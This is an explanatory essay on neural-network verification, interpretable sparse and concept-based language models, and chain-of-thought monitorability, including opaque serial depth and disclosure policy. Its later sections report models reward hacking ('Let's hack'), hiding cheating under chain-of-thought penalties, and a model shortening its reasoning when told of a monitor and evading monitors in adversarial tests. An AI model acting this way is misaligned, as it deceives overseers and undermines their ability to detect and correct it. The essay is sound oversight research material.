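A computer can easily work out what every unit does for a single image, but a robustness proof has to cover every permitted variation of that image. If a unit's sum stays positive for all the variations, the proof tool can treat the unit as passing the sum on unchanged. If the sum stays negative for all of them, the tool can replace the unit with zero. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) call both kinds of unit stable in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*.

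If the sum can be positive or negative, the tool may have to consider both cases. Ten undecided units have 1,024 combinations, and 100 have about 10^30. Tools can rule out many combinations early, but the time still grows exponentially in the worst case. Size is therefore as poor a guide to how hard a network is to check as it is for chips. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided, to be much easier to check than one with 200 ReLUs, all undecided.

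ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, shows that this difficulty can come from the design alone. It makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network with fewer stable units, without changing the function the network computes. The 2026 competition included 120 cases of original and rewritten networks. Two tools solved them all, but another, NNV, solved fewer than half.

To find out which units are stable, a tool needs bounds on each unit's sum. Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation. Suppose the input z lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes z + 2, another computes 2 − z, and the output adds the two. The output is always 4, because the z terms cancel. But interval arithmetic only bounds it between 3 and 5, because it adds the first unit's range (2 to 3) to the second's (1 to 2) without accounting for their shared input. In a deep network,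 such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the tool treats many stable units as undecided.

### Training for easier proof

Xiao and colleagues tried to train networks with fewer undecided units and fewer connections. They started with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to make it misclassify them, and then added one change at a time. The table gives their results for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a tenth of its range.

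| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| Adding a penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| Deleting weights close to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |
| Removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Adding a penalty on undecided units | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 seconds |

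The solving time fell by a factor of about 6,000, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The factor is approximate because the proof tool had an hour per image on 100 images for the first network, and two minutes per image on 10,000 images for the others. Most of the speedup came from making the weights sparse, which leaves the proof tool with fewer variables.

The penalty in the last row uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's sum. Training adds −tanh(1 + l × u) to the quantity it minimises. If l is 1 and u is 3, the unit is stable and the penalty is close to −1. If l is −2 and u is 2, the unit is undecided and the penalty is close to +1. Training therefore tends to move both bounds to the same side of zero.

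A stronger penalty on undecided units made proofs 65 times as fast as no penalty, but lowered accuracy by a percentage point. Digits are an easy task, and accuracy fell much further on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. With changes of up to 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The network became easier to check but slightly less robust, as the share of images on which it withstood a strong attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%.

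Interval bound propagation is more direct. During training, the computer calculates interval bounds for the whole network and penalises the worst output they allow, so the network learns weights that make these quick-to-compute bounds tight. Xiao and colleagues cite 2018 work by Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks this way and then checked them with an exact proof tool. Researchers call these methods certified training.

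Stable units limit what a network can express. If every unit is stable across a region of inputs, each one either always passes on its sum or always outputs zero, so the whole network is linear in that region. Xiao and colleagues suspected that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier might need more unstable units than their penalty left it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that interval analysis is also limited, because for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that it cannot prove.

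Ladner and colleagues report results for newer networks that combine adversarial training with interval bounds. Each network has seven layers, and a proof tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Accuracy is lower on TinyImageNet because it has 200 categories.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Proved robust | Proofs that ran out of time |
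|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 2/255, this is a large improvement on the best result Xiao and colleagues listed in 2018, 68.28% accuracy with 53.89% proved. At 8/255, the share proved has hardly changed since 2018, when one network reached 35.20%, although its developers allowed slightly smaller changes and tested only 500 images.

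Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even the best network in the table is a good deal less accurate. That loss might be tolerable in a system that can pass doubtful images to a person, but not in one that has to recognise every pedestrian.

The wide network was slightly more accurate, but the tool ran out of time on it more than twice as often. Across all six networks in this test, 2,994 of the 60,000 proof attempts timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

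### The sizes that proof tools can handle

Researchers have compared their proof tools in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases on the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

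The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier in a benchmark from 2022. Some of its cases allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far less to prove than if all 150,528 colour values could change. A network with only 275 parameters, part of a stability check on a flying robot, was harder for most tools than many larger networks. Two tools solved all 80 of its cases, and no other tool solved more than nine.

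Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, appear in the competition only in greatly simplified form. One benchmark uses two image transformers that were cut to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make proof feasible, with one standard component replaced by another that is easier to analyse. These models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large.

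The tools have improved a great deal. Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases in less than two minutes each. Vibecheck, the tool that came second overall, was written in two months by an AI coding assistant directed by two researchers. AI may therefore reduce the work of building proof tools, as it has begun to do for hardware proofs.

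A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. The competition's organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, an established entrant, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require each tool to output its proofs so that others can check them. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its results, so a borderline case may come out differently on an actual computer.

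### Aviation and frozen models

Aviation guidance contains a simpler restriction. EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before submitting them for approval, but not models that keep learning in service. If a model's weights change after approval, the evidence that supported the approval may no longer apply. The NRC requires a tested device to accurately represent the installed one for a similar reason.

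Freezing a model stops it from changing but does not make it simpler. A frozen network can have as many undecided units as one that is still learning, and its internal computation can be just as hard to read. This restriction therefore supports the case for controlling how developers train and update models, but it offers little evidence on whether they should choose an architecture that is easier to check.

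EASA has been turning this guidance into formal rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal prepares the industry for requirements on AI that assists people or works with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

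EASA has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and advanced automation that may operate with no person present. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning and still freeze it before approval, so adding the method does not by itself allow models that learn in service.

In a 2026 discussion paper for aviation authorities, EASA lists the evidence it expects about an AI system, including robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking which version is in use). In principle, an applicant could supply all of this for a model that nobody can read.

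### Language models with few connections

A developer who cannot prove much about a language model may still want its workings to be readable by people. In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit affects many others and may respond to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

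They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, fixing each removed part at its average value. The remaining parts were the model's circuit for that task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance on the task, which confirmed that the model used it.

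Gao and colleagues then worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second.
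4. The model uses that value to choose the closing mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, so they predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is the best evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

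The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. The researchers could follow its two main steps, but its parts were less cleanly separated.

Gao and colleagues had an advantage in all three cases because they knew which task they were looking for. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might be able to trace it without that knowledge. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the components left out of the explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

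A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability. By comparison, making the SIC processor core's timing easier to analyse slowed it by only a few per cent. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. The claim that the lost performance is tolerable therefore doesn't hold for general-purpose language models of this kind.

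Sparse models may still be useful for research. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of them, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to learn which patterns to look for in larger models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between their internal values. When they changed the value that represented the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

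*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can explain single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that they can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, which is not true of ordinary models. This supports the idea that sparsity makes a model easier to read, but sparsity does not reduce the amount of computation these models need.

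### Language models built around named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first identifies which named concepts apply to its input and then calculates its answer from them. For example, a bird classifier might first identify the wing colour and beak shape. No fixed list of concepts can describe everything in ordinary text, so researchers later added a separate channel for information the list leaves out.

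The company Guide Labs applied this design to a language model with 8 billion parameters, far more than any of the sparse models, which it released in February 2026 and described in *Steerling-8B* (2026). According to the technical report that followed in June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company first built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, with over 33,000 concepts. The model uses a transformer to process the text, and an extra layer then divides the result into three parts: known concepts from the list, unknown concepts that the model discovered during training, and a residual that belongs to no concept.

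The model's score for each possible word is the sum of contributions from these three parts. Suppose a word scores 5.0, with 3.0 from a known concept for legal contracts, 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. A user can see these amounts and, without retraining the model, suppress the legal concept, which lowers the score to 2.0.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effects of different data and training. A better test compared models with and without the layer across a thousandfold range of computing. Guide Labs found that the layer imposed a small penalty that stayed constant with scale, and that its measures of readability improved as the models grew. The company made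 all these measurements itself, so they need independent confirmation, but they suggest a far smaller penalty than sparse weights impose.

*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports thousands of unknown concepts that people could recognise, including concepts for British spelling, words for "you" in six languages and broken text encoding. So people can understand some of the unknown part, but these examples don't show how much.

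### Whether training moves computation out of sight

Training can move a computation into whatever part of a network the constraint leaves free, whereas a circuit that a designer leaves out of a chip cannot reappear elsewhere by itself. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model's release, raises the related objection that training rewards the model for matching its internal values to labelled concepts, so the model might learn to display the right labels without using them to make its decisions. The post connects this with "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it, which can teach the model to pass the inspection.

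Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a layer that forces every prediction through concepts people can interpret, but the technical report also allows for unknown concepts and a residual. The transformer before this layer is not readable in the same way, so it could compute an answer in a form nobody has labelled and express only the result as concepts.

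Guide Labs replies that an explanation should match what happens when someone changes the model. Each concept contributes directly to the score, so suppressing it has a predictable effect. The company also found that larger models relied more on concepts and less on the residual for each prediction. This is a good answer to the objection that the concepts have no effect on the output, but it does not show that a label fully describes what its concept has come to represent, or how the transformer came to activate it.

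Sparse models are less exposed to this objection because the limit applies to almost all their weights. The main exception is a table of how often one token follows another, which is easy to understand. Gao and colleagues also did not reward the models for circuits that looked readable, so training did not directly encourage the models to imitate readability. But the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also did other work, especially in harder tasks. The researchers suggest that wider models might fix this, but accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

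## Keeping a language model's reasoning in readable text

Sparse weights and named concepts are attempts to make a model's internal values readable. The leading language models already produce a chain of thought that people can read without such changes. This is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A company can have a second model read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

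Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning through ordinary design decisions. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding how to build and train models. Two constraints follow from the warning. One is to avoid architectures that allow extensive latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning carried in a model's internal numbers instead of written text. The other is to avoid rewarding or penalising the contents of the chain of thought during training.

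### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer usually produces text one token at a time, making one pass through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current and earlier tokens, but a higher layer cannot send its results back down. Those results can reach the lower layers only through the token the model writes, which it reads as input on its next pass.

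Suppose a puzzle takes 500 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model has 60 layers that can each do one step. One pass covers at most 60 steps, so the model needs nine passes and has to write down an intermediate result after each of the first eight. Real layers do not divide the work this neatly, but they have the same kind of limit. Wider layers let the model do more at once, but that does not help when each step depends on the previous one.

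Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. People may still not understand that text, since a model could in principle give words its own meanings. In practice, models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and tend to use words roughly as people do.

Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. This habit is useful but less dependable, because training could remove it without making the model worse at the task. A model also may not need to write anything before a harmful act that takes little reasoning, such as deleting a database with one command.

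### Measuring how much a model can do silently

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. Counting layers gives a rough estimate, but engineers disagree on what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. It breaks a model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as additions and multiplications, and counts the operations on the longest path. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step.

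The exact depth is the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant table of every input and answer would count as a shallow circuit. Nobody can search all possible circuits, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, find a bound as follows:

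1. Mark the points in the computation that count as readable, normally the input and output tokens.
2. From each readable point, trace back through the operations that produced it, stopping wherever the path reaches another readable point.
3. Add up the operations along the way, following the deepest branch wherever the path splits. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n operations, rounded up, because the circuit can add pairs in parallel.
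4. Take the largest total.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLUs each, and one output. The first hidden layer adds 2 to the bound, 1 for a multiplication and 1 for a ReLU. The second adds 4, because it also sums four numbers, which counts as 2. The output adds 3, for a multiplication and another sum of four numbers, so the bound for the whole network is 9.

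They also worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length | Result from automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

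Doubling the length of the text adds only 16 to the bound for the 12B model. The automatic calculator takes a few seconds, while a person can need several hours. Its results are about 28% too high because it misses some ways to merge operations. It needs only the architecture, so a developer can run it on a model that does not exist yet.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel blocks. The result was 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, although both models use a similar number of parameters per token. They suggest that this architecture probably reduces depth. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, so its use of parallel blocks may not account for all of the difference.

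Changes to how information flows matter much more than changes in size. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in each internal vector, and C is the number of reasoning steps.

| Architecture | How the bound grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
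| Latent reasoning, which feeds the final internal state back in as the next input | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps between conversations | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion, which revises many tokens at once over several rounds | Same as one pass, if each round's text counts as readable |

If Gemma 3 12B took 1,000 latent steps before answering, its bound would rise from 8,754 to about 8.8 million. These figures describe what an architecture permits, not what a trained model does with it. They also depend on what someone decides to count as readable. For example, a text diffusion model scores as low as an ordinary transformer, but its half-finished drafts may not set out an argument anyone could follow.

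### A definition that developers can apply before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to decide whether a point in the computation is readable. The first, which requires a finished model, is to test whether people, or a model standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from what appears at that point. The second is to look at what training optimised that point to do.

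Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second method into a set of rules. They wrote it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call their measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point counts as readable under these conditions:

- The model began by learning to imitate material that people understand, such as text, code or images, and the point originally produced samples of that material.
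- It can output only tokens whose meanings came from that initial training, apart from a few with a defined purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
- The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.
- Training does not adjust the model by tracing errors back through the tokens as if they were continuous numbers.

The third condition stops a company from getting around the others by training a model to encode its internal state as long passages of ordinary-looking text and decode them on the next pass. Such a model would appear to reason in words, but the words would only be a code for its internal numbers.

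An engineer can check these conditions from the architecture, the training plan and the way the company intends to run the model. Anyone worried about a design can therefore object before the company spends money on training, just as Lungu and Sorin wanted chip architects to consider verification at the design stage. But NLS depth doesn't reflect what ordinary training does afterwards, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

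Sheffield and colleagues also changed how to count operations. Any function of two 32-bit values counts as one step, and the circuit may have at most 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and S tokens of text, this gives roughly

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, for a total of 5,160. Doubling the width adds 240. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing each token, would reach 10,320 with two loops. Giving the original model 1,000 latent reasoning steps would raise the total to 5.16 million.

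No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown little in recent years except with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has unusually high depth for its number of layers because some of its components pass an internal state along the text. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they attribute this to a flaw in their measure, which counts long chains of very small calculations as substantial reasoning. They add that the measure would miss some changes in how models communicate. For example, if several models already reasoned deeply in latent states and then began exchanging those states instead of text, the depth might hardly change.

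### What latent reasoning gains and what it hides

Reasoning in latent states takes fewer steps than writing the reasoning out, which makes a model cheaper to run. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared latent and written reasoning in versions of a small, 1-billion-parameter Llama model. CODI and SIM-CoT both train a model to reason in latent states, and SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each state back into a written step.

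| Version | Accuracy on school maths problems | Accuracy on common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written reasoning | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

Latent reasoning improved the model's maths a little over four fifths as much as written reasoning did. On the common-sense questions, both kinds made the model less accurate. A company would therefore have chosen latent reasoning here to save computing, not to get better answers. Larger models might gain more.

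The researchers then tested how well a monitor could detect when a model relied on a hint. They gave each model the same question with and without a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. If adding the sentence changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they counted the model as relying on the hint. They showed the monitor only the version with the hint, so it could not compare the two answers. Some of the original models hardly used hints, so the researchers first trained all the models to use them.

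One kind of monitor was a language model trained to read text. For latent reasoning, a translation method first converted the internal states into words. The other kind was a probe, a small classifier trained on the monitored model's internal values as it produced its answer. Each score below is the probability that a monitor ranks a random case where the model relied on a hint above a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first score in each pair is for questions from the dataset the monitor was trained on, and is calculated from the average change the researchers report. The second is for a different dataset.

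| Model and monitor | Maths | Common-sense and social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text monitor | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| CODI, translated text | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, translated text | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internal values mattered more than whether the model wrote out its reasoning. In maths, a model's reliance on a hint was usually detectable, because its answer contradicted its last written calculation in 79% of cases, compared with 4% when it had not relied on the hint. On the common-sense questions, it was easier to argue plausibly for the suggested answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with reasoning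 from a random question, which forced a mismatch, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

This is evidence against the claim that latent reasoning must make a model impossible to monitor, but it covers an easy case. A model can copy a hint in a single pass, so the experiment does not test the long planning that a transformer has to write down. The probe also learned from labelled examples of the exact behaviour it had to detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody thought to train a probe for. The results for latent models also generalised less well to new questions, especially outside maths, and earlier research suggests that latent states contribute little to answering common-sense questions.

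Researchers at Google DeepMind have found that they can often interpret the latent states of DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this work but expect such methods to become less effective as models grow. Neither group has publicly tested a latent reasoning model as capable as today's leading systems.

### Rewarding or penalising the chain of thought

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for getting the right result. If they also penalise suspicious passages in the chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by leaving such passages out. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong pressure of this kind could teach a model to keep cheating without mentioning it. A developer who sees a cleaner chain of thought may wrongly conclude that the model has stopped cheating.

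Pressure on the chain of thought can also be indirect. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the final answer, so training answers to look harmless can change the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues add that developers might use the chain of thought to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, then train again. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose cheating does not show in the text. If companies let users read the chain of thought, complaints could push them to make it look respectable.

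Letting graders see some of a model's chains of thought during training seems to do little harm. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning, but it discovered that automated graders had accidentally seen them while training some recent models. It checked whether this had damaged monitorability and found little reason for concern, though it still expects that enough pressure from grading would cause harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The incidents show that such a policy needs checks, since OpenAI broke its own without noticing at the time.

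Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor or read even when nobody grades the text. OpenAI researchers tracked GPT-5.1 and o3 through training and found no substantial overall loss of monitorability. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their chains of thought became shorter and monitorability fell. Other researchers have seen leading models drift from standard English into odd uses of words. When OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language interpretations beside them.

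The constraint can reduce safety as well as performance. Process supervision rewards a model for reasoning well, not just for reaching the right answer, and it could help where people find the answer hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues accept that developers might reasonably use it if it made models much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. A complete ban on training the chain of thought is a precaution, because nobody yet knows how much training pressure is safe, or what kind.

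### Whether the text matches the computation

Even text that reads well may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish several ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra forward passes that writing allows, while the words reveal little about what it computes in those passes. Or its exact wording may carry information an ordinary reader would not notice.

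Each problem needs a different test. Researchers detect justification after the fact by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. They test whether the answer depends on the text by altering or deleting part of it and checking whether the answer gets worse. Rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning tests whether the model relies on the particular words. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

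A low opaque serial depth shows that the results of long reasoning have to pass through tokens, but not that the tokens explain them. Tokens carry much less information than internal states. In the mixture-of-experts model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, each token is one of 151,936 possibilities, or about 17 bits, whereas each internal vector has 2,048 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues mention an argument that this limit could lead a model to pack extra meaning into its words.

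An incomplete account of a model's reasoning can still be useful for monitoring, because a monitor needs only a warning sign. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. But a harmless-looking chain of thought does not prove that the model is safe.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that was harder to monitor than the ones before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths. According to Davies and Bearman, the card also reported that Astra can complete a much wider range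 of tasks without any chain of thought.

Astra also adjusts what it writes more readily than earlier models. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying that telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. Before Astra, OpenAI had reported that models had difficulty controlling their reasoning text, which it found reassuring, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. In earlier tests, models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra-class models could do so under adversarial conditions.

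OpenAI also reported seeing no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A model can be better behaved and still be harder to check, but part of the evidence for its good behaviour comes from monitoring, so that evidence is weaker when the model is harder to monitor.

The cause is unclear. Press reports said Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of the company's current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, because those models may have been shallower than GPT-4.

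If that increase explains much of the change, a modest rise in depth can seriously reduce monitorability, and a rule aimed only at unlimited latent reasoning would have allowed Astra. If it does not, something else was responsible, and a limit on depth would not have prevented the change. Outsiders need more information about the architecture to tell which is true.

Other models besides Astra have this problem. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind said that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging compared to past models", although its chain of thought remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

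### Disclosure, a ban or a measured commitment

The industry already had a voluntary norm in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief published in January by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The brief recommends architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other methods give similar insight, and recommends against training the text to "look nice". Both recommendations apply only "all else equal", so a company that expects a large gain in capability can follow the brief and still choose the less monitorable design. The brief does not call for public access to raw chains of thought, on the grounds that publicity could create pressure to tidy them up.

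Disclosure would at least let others see such choices. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model, including prototypes used only internally, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would also publish a policy on trading monitorability for performance and, about every six months, give outside experts the unredacted results of their monitorability tests.

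Davies and Bearman propose five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture;
- how easily people can read the text;
- how well it does on tests of whether it matches the model's reasoning;
- what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system;
- how much better a monitor does with the text than with actions alone.

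Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that each of the five indicators had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. The companies use different tests, so outsiders cannot compare the results directly. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests for others to use, which could make comparison easier.

Secrecy is a serious obstacle to reporting depth, because a company's architecture is among its most valuable information, but depth reveals less than a full description would. Redwood Research suggests that an outside evaluator could verify the figure without seeing the design by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. A company could also make its figure look smaller by searching harder for a shallow circuit, so Redwood Research recommends reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's, with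 the same method applied to both.

Disclosure may also ease competitive pressure. Latent reasoning could make models cheaper and more capable, so a company that gives it up may fear that its rivals won't. Regular reports would show whether those rivals had given it up too. But OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway, so Davies and Bearman doubt that reputational pressure is enough.

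A ban on latent reasoning would be stricter. Opaque serial depth gives it a fairly precise definition, but the limit is hard to set. A cap of 20,000 on NLS depth would permit every open model that reasons in text, but also let the 60-layer model from the earlier example loop three times, for a depth of 15,480. A much lower cap would forbid some ordinary transformers. A ban would also forbid a latent design that researchers had learned to read and allow an ordinary transformer whose text had become unreadable.

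Some safety researchers therefore propose a rule based on test results. A company could use a model, even internally, only if the company's monitoring still caught the model after testers trained it to carry out difficult sabotage unnoticed. The monitoring could include any interpretability method the company uses in practice. If the model failed the test, the company could improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. People on both sides of the disagreement about latent reasoning could accept this rule, since a harmless design would pass.

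Critics of that proposal object mainly to its timing. By the time anyone can run the test, the company has paid for the training and many employees want to release the model. Those employees will dispute whether the testers pushed the model too hard and whether a small fix to the monitor is enough. Intel could switch off its faulty transactional memory because programs had a fallback, but a company that trained a model to reason in latent states may have to train it again. Sabotage tests also cover only behaviour that someone thought to test.

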